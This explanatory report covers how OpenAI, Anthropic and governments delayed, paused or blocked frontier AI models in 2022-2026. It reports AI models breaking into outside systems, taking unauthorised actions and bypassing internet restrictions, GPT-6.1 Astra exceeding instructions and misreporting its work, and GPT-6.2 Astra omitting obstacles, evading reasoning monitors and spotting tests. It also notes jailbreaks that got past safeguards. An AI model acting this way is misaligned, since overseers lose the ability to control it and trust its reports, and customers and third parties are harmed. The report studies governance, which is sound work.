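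The employees therefore look more like several coalitions than one. They could agree on a request to the government, but delaying a particular model would divide them more sharply. Safety researchers might want another month of tests, while the people who trained the model might want it released and the sales team might have promised it to customers. A chief executive doesn't need all of their support. If the safety researchers resign but the engineers stay, the company can still launch the model, though it will know less about what might go wrong.

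### Did the letter cause the training pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic was investigating unauthorised actions by its own models. These incidents were an obvious common cause of the letter and the pauses, though some people in the industry gave the letter credit for the pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?"

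The timing makes it doubtful that the letter caused OpenAI's pause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, a week before the July 28 letter. By July 30, Axios had reported Altman's statement that the breach had forced the company to pause training. However, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates a two-week pause at OpenAI to August. The accounts may describe different pauses, or one that began in July and continued into August. If OpenAI stopped training before the letter, the letter could at most have encouraged it to extend the pause.

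The letter may have influenced Anthropic more. The company paused training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. When it announced the pause around the start of September, it gave the incidents as the reason, though it also cited the letter as a sign of support for coordination across the industry. Amodei had signed the letter himself, so he may have wanted to slow down whether or not his staff did.

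The letter may still have made the pauses easier to defend. A chief executive who stops training can tell investors that many of the company's best researchers, and researchers at rival companies, share the concern. Internal messages from late July could show whether anyone used that argument, but neither company has published them. On August 28, a month after its chief scientist and chief research officer signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

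## When have developers delayed or halted a model, and who decided?

OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have held back a model or paused training over safety or security at least eight times between 2022 and 2026. In four cases the company kept a model from the public, and in the other four it interrupted training. A company can release models it has already trained while training is paused, or keep training the next model after cancelling a release, though the two kinds of decision are often confused in headlines.

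Both companies described the decisions as their own but did not name the person who had the final say. The table therefore lists who announced or explained each stop, and that person may not have made the decision.

| Stop | What stopped | Concern | Who announced or explained it | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Release | Unfamiliar technology; starting a race | Dario Amodei, years later | About six months | Lost the chance to launch before ChatGPT |
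| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Release | High-risk areas needed more tests | Sam Altman | About three weeks | No figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | Cyberattacks | Anthropic; Amodei on the cost | February to June | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training and research | A break-in by its models; Astra's cyber abilities | OpenAI and Altman | Two weeks for some models, longer for others | "Great cost", no total |
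| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its models | Anthropic | Several weeks | No figure |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model got around limits on internet access | OpenAI | No end date when announced | One model abandoned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Exceeding instructions; misreporting its work | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Permanent | No figure |
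| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of training | Theft of the weights; alignment | Amodei | At least six weeks | Possible lost revenue |

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The table leaves out this case, which Anthropic did not choose.

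### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company delayed the model's release by roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was, and that the company didn't want to start a race.

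ChatGPT started the race anyway. Amodei thought that by delaying, Anthropic had arguably passed up the chance to have ChatGPT's success itself, with "real commercial consequences". But nobody at Anthropic could have known in 2022 how large those consequences would be, and the company had no customers to lose because it had never sold a product. Amodei said only that "we" made the choice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not exist yet, so the decision presumably lay with him, the other founders and the board.

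OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model was shorter and probably much cheaper. On July 12, 2025, Altman announced that the company would delay the model, due the following week, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He didn't know how long this would take. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* noted that OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer. OpenAI published the weights on August 5.

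OpenAI planned to give this model away, so a few weeks' delay would have cost it little revenue. Waiting was also unusually valuable because OpenAI could not retrieve the weights after publishing them. Altman's announcement therefore shows that a chief executive will delay a launch when the delay loses little revenue and a mistake would be permanent. It is weaker evidence of what he would do with a product that brought in billions of dollars.

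Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to it because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Amodei later wrote that models like it could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, he said on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months over its competitors.

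Anthropic restricted access to the model, but according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. Most potential attackers would still have had to wait until June, which gave defenders time to repair their systems.

The Mythos delay is the best public evidence that a developer will accept a large commercial cost to protect people outside the company. But the estimate of that cost is Amodei's own, and Anthropic would also have suffered if criminals had used its model to attack a bank. The case doesn't count against selectorate theory's prediction about chief executives whom investors can remove, because Amazon and Google could not vote to remove Amodei.

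### Launches that went ahead

Developers have also released models after their own staff raised concerns or their tests showed possible dangers. Their reasons have included a fixed launch date and a judgement that new safeguards had dealt with the danger.

| Launch | Concern | Who raised it | Why the company went ahead | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Rushed safety tests | Safety staff | OpenAI considered the tests adequate | The model stayed in use |
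| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Its behaviour felt "off" | Some expert testers | Test scores and user trials looked good | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It might help novices make biological weapons | Anthropic's tests | Stricter safeguards | The model went on sale with those safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Critical" cyber abilities | OpenAI's tests | New safeguards and restricted cyber abilities | Selected organisations got it first, then paying customers |
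| GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | "Critical" cyber abilities; incomplete reports of its work | OpenAI's tests | Stronger safeguards; most alignment results matched GPT-6 Astra's | The model went on sale |

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. The company's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

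OpenAI's testers finished testing GPT-4o, and the company concluded that the model was safe enough to release. The complaint was that the launch date determined how much testing they could do. Under those conditions, a head of safety who wants more time has to argue for delaying a launch that the rest of the company is already preparing to celebrate, and has little evidence of a fault because the tests have barely begun.

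OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, so that it would praise bad ideas and encourage users' doubts or anger. OpenAI admitted in May that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly "off". But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. It launched the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

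OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future releases even when the metrics were good. Testers had noticed the problem but could express only a vague unease, and the company weighed this against measurements that seemed to show an improvement. The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because users who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly.

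OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it hosted the model. xAI could respond the same way in July 2025, when an update led its chatbot, Grok, to post hateful messages. According to PhoneArena, the company took Grok offline, deleted some of the posts and changed Grok's instructions.

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME (*New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*) that Claude Opus 4 had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. The company wasn't sure that the danger was severe but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with better security against theft, defences against attempts to trick it, and extra systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests.

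Kaplan, who was explaining why the model was safe to sell, was also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people responsible for approving it. He had a commercial reason to get the safeguards ready in time, because Anthropic was earning more than $2 billion a year from Claude, and he told TIME that the company "really" didn't want to affect customers. Such pressure can speed up work on safeguards, but it can also make people more willing to believe that the safeguards are good enough.

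Anthropic had changed one of its requirements before this launch. In 2023 it had promised that before training a model like Opus 4, it would define the next, stricter level of safeguards and the tests for detecting when a model was close to needing them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not fully kept this promise. The company replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current rules defined the level of ability that would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic was following its 2025 rules, but a customer relying on the 2023 version would have expected more preparation.

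### The summer pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under new controls, giving priority to safety and alignment research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained smaller models to look for signs of misbehaviour.

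Some work stopped for less than two weeks and some for longer, though news reports often described it all as a two-week pause. None of the stoppages required OpenAI to withdraw the models its customers were already using.

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced work on safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, though the breach had made them more urgent. The other reason it gave was that Astra, its next model, might have Critical cyber abilities.

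Most of the pause's cost is unknown. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the breach. The higher figure is about 0.15 per cent of OpenAI's revenue that quarter. The new monitoring could easily cost more over time, because it adds roughly $20 million to every $100 million spent on the computing it covers. Neither figure includes the cost of idle chips or the sales OpenAI lost by finishing its models later.

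In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. About two weeks later, it disclosed its own pause of several weeks, so it may already have paused when Axios described OpenAI as the first to pause.

The two statements could both be true if they concerned different models or if the pause had ended by mid-August. Anthropic later said in its prospectus that it had suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. That wording suggests lower-risk training continued.

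Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that automatically blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of ones each company chose for itself when something went wrong.

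OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after warning that the model might be Critical, but it restricted access. Selected organisations got the model first, followed by paying customers, while people on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

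For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw. It planned to relax these limits gradually for vetted security specialists, who need to test whether flaws are real, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI argued that releasing the model this way would let customers use its other abilities and defenders use its cyber abilities, while keeping the cyber abilities from most attackers. That depends on the refusals holding up against people trying hard to get around them.

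OpenAI described Astra at its launch as the best-aligned model in the world. Six days later, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The amended version said that an absence of failures in testing did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. These simulations can't show how often Astra would carry out such attacks on real systems.

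### The September pause

On September 20 an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether the run should stop. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

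The staff took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August procedure allowed. They had the authority to stop the run and the information they needed, and nobody is known to have opposed them. The delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what the rules required. The authority to stop a run is less useful if staff have to work out during an emergency whether they are supposed to use it.

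The following Friday, OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI has not published the model's training cost and did not name who ordered the pause.

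The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Pauses may therefore become routine, and a developer could then plan its budget and launch dates around them. A chief executive can defend an expected pause more easily because it disrupts fewer plans.

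### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The cancellation was separate from the training pause, and a different model had got around the internet restrictions.

OpenAI's testers found that the new model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding "laziness" and staying within what the user had authorised, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News'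 *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Who formally made the decision is not public. Jain explained the decision, and Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, but the framework covers catastrophic risks, and a model that oversteps its instructions may not count as one. Altman could have made the decision himself, delegated it to Jain or followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee could also have ordered the company to hold the model back.

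The cancellation is good evidence that safety staff can influence a release at OpenAI, but not that they could have stopped this one if Altman had wanted to go ahead. He had publicly supported a slowdown that month, so he may have needed little persuading.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did would mostly harm the customers who gave it work, and they could switch to a competitor. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model in the same series. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so there was no market reaction to measure, but investors were still willing to put more money into the company in November.

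By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was also Critical for cybersecurity, and was OpenAI's first release with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI research. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of realising when it was being tested.

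OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of incomplete reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may have passed because this fault was much less pronounced than in the older model, which also acted without permission. OpenAI has not published results that would let outsiders compare the two. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra, and adjusted the model's refusals after finding that the model had become easier to trick.

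OpenAI may in effect have required each model to be about as well aligned as the last one it released. That would explain both decisions, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, while GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched GPT-6 Astra. Such a standard would be weaker than it sounds. thezvi argued that similar scores mean a developer is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. A more capable model can also do more damage even if it misbehaves no more often than the last one.

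OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised GPT-6.2 Astra at 20 per cent less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra. Customers who had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October therefore had a cheaper and more capable model within about two months. Cancelling a model is much less damaging when the next is nearly ready, so a company that releases models frequently can more easily cancel some of them.

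### Anthropic's postponed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first phase of training, so the model did not yet exist, but *Fortune*'s original headline described the delay as a pause in the model's release.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The company also decided not to use a new frontier model to research more capable successors during the model's first 14 days, though safety research could continue.

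Anthropic also paused the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, according to Tech Trenches. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so customers were not waiting for the postponed training run to get new models.

Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks if its competitors kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic could lose less than six weeks if its staff use the time to prepare a better training run, or if it shortens the later stages.

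Anthropic's shares opened about 7 per cent higher that day and closed up 15.9 per cent, at $106.45 (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That added roughly $260 billion to the company's market value. The rise doesn't establish that investors welcomed the delay, let alone that they valued it at close to that amount.

Investors had been able to read about the delay five weeks before the announcement. In its prospectus of October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anyone who read the prospectus before buying shares should already have taken this into account. The announcement added details and proposed laws that would slow every leading developer. Investors might like that proposal for their own reasons. One critic quoted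 by Freedom Bunker thought such laws would favour established companies that can afford lawyers.

The shares also joined widely followed MSCI indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy them (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). That could help explain why the rise more than doubled between the morning and the close. But joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

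Anthropic's shares were volatile anyway, ranging from $73.85 to $123.20 in little more than a week (*Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100*, 2026). The safest conclusion is that the announcement did not cause a visible fall. That matters to a chief executive who fears investors' reaction, but investors can easily accept a six-week delay when the company has plenty of cash and new products on sale.

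### What the public doesn't see

A developer can postpone a model for months without disclosing that it was nearly ready. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it had been holding the model back since February. It disclosed its summer training pause only after several weeks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee won't disclose whether it has ever stopped a release. The companies may therefore have been more cautious than the table suggests, especially if staff usually fix faults before anyone sets a launch date.

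Companies also choose which delays to talk about. Amodei described the first Claude's delay after an interviewer said a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's mission as marketing and asked for examples. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump. In both cases, the decision was useful evidence that the company could be trusted.

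Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic's warnings about AI regularly appear close to a product launch or fundraising effort, though its author admitted he couldn't prove the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any statement will fall near a launch. His stronger point is about verification, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will necessarily see training begin in January. He still believed the company had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

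Outsiders also tend to learn that staff objected to a release only if someone talks to a journalist, a lawsuit exposes internal messages or the model visibly misbehaves. Suppose testers object to ten models, and the company delays three and releases the other seven on schedule. If it announces every delay but only one of the seven launches causes a scandal, the public sees three delays and one bad launch, so the company appears to have listened to its testers three times out of four instead of three times out of ten.

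Amodei has written that Anthropic repeatedly gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but thought that at other times it doesn't, or that circumstances leave it little choice. Checking either claim would require a list of every model whose testers asked for a delay, with the date of the request, who answered it and what the answer was, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one.

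## Who outside the company can stop a release?

Outside evaluators and government testers can mostly only examine a model and publish what they find. California can fine a developer but can't block a model. The European Commission can have a model taken off the European market. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models under a law that Congress wrote to control exports.

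### Evaluators who look and publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators this kind of access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had such access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

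Neither company is known to have given its assessors a veto over releases. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but METR works at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks, and that legislators made it binding only later.

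Assessors could still affect a release by informing people with more power. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depend on what employees show them, and an assessor's report would give them a second source. A chief executive who expects a critical report may also fix the fault before it comes out. A report that appears after the launch has less effect.

Government bodies also test models. On September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published its finding that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. Its investigators got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according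 to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office released its report in November, but it cannot make the companies act on it.

### Laws that penalise developers or allow a recall

| Law | When it applies | What a developer must do | Largest fine | Can an authority block or recall a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy; publish a report on each new model by its release | $1 million per violation | No |
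| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines and recalls since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of its most capable models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the European Union |

New York's legislature originally went further than California's. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

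Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than California's $1 million. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before they launch a model, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

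The act's Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it while Meta refused. Signatories define in advance how much risk is acceptable, assess each model against that level and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework to record why it accepted a risk and what could make that judgement wrong. OpenAI still chooses the acceptable level, but the Commission can now challenge the choice.

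### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

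The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

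At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

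Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that requiring this of every developer would halt all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

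A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it worked on the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). The government hasn't published that evaluation, so Anthropic's argument is easier to check, though Anthropic also had the most to gain from downplaying the danger.

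On June 26 Lutnick allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

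Lutnick used a letter to do in an afternoon what would probably have taken Anthropic's trustees weeks. Kessler testified that such a letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

The legal basis was doubtful, however. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which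 suggests that existing law may not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The case also shows how a backer without votes, such as Amazon, can affect a release. Amazon gave important information to people who had the power to act on it. There is no evidence that Jassy asked for a withdrawal, and he also told Bessent he was worried about other companies' models.

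### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model without an order to do so. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

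On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve individual customers. OpenAI had judged that the model's cyber abilities were below the Critical level, so its own rules would have allowed a wider release with adequate safeguards. It said publicly that this kind of government process shouldn't become the norm.

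Government testers then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer their questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI made the model generally available two days later. A White House official rejected the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

### Does voluntary review work as licensing?

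President Trump signed the order behind this process, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agency's test is classified. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

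The administration completed the detailed framework in August but has kept it secret. In November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether participating developers may also share their models with other governments.

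The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer can refuse a review, but it knows what happened to Anthropic and can't rule out getting a similar letter. Kessler encouraged this reading when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. In June, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

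GPT-5.6 fits the argument well, because two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked. But OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, starting before the order against Anthropic, so it may have cooperated partly for other reasons. A company with a strong legal case could also refuse and go to court, but few would want to do so over a new product, since even a successful lawsuit could take longer than the product stays competitive.

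Ordinary licensing would in some ways be easier on developers, because applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. A developer that hasn't seen the secret framework can't tell whether its model will cause trouble. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read it are big, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

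### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

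| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

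Whether a regulator has to block a release or approve it matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure, because a model that needs approval waits while officials decide, whereas one that doesn't can go on sale. The MONITOR Act would require approval, reversing the usual situation in which a scheduled launch goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. It would also delay safe models whenever the regulator had a backlog.

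In an earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trahan proposed that the government accredit private organisations to work inside the leading developers and call in federal and state enforcers when a company falls short. These outside assessors still wouldn't have a veto, but they could report to enforcers who did.

Even if Congress acted quickly, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks.

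### Should a private company decide alone?

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but worried that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and some customers promised to switch to Anthropic after the cancellation. Even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, Google, Meta or SpaceX might not. Jackson also doubted that OpenAI had earned enough trust to make such decisions, because it seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

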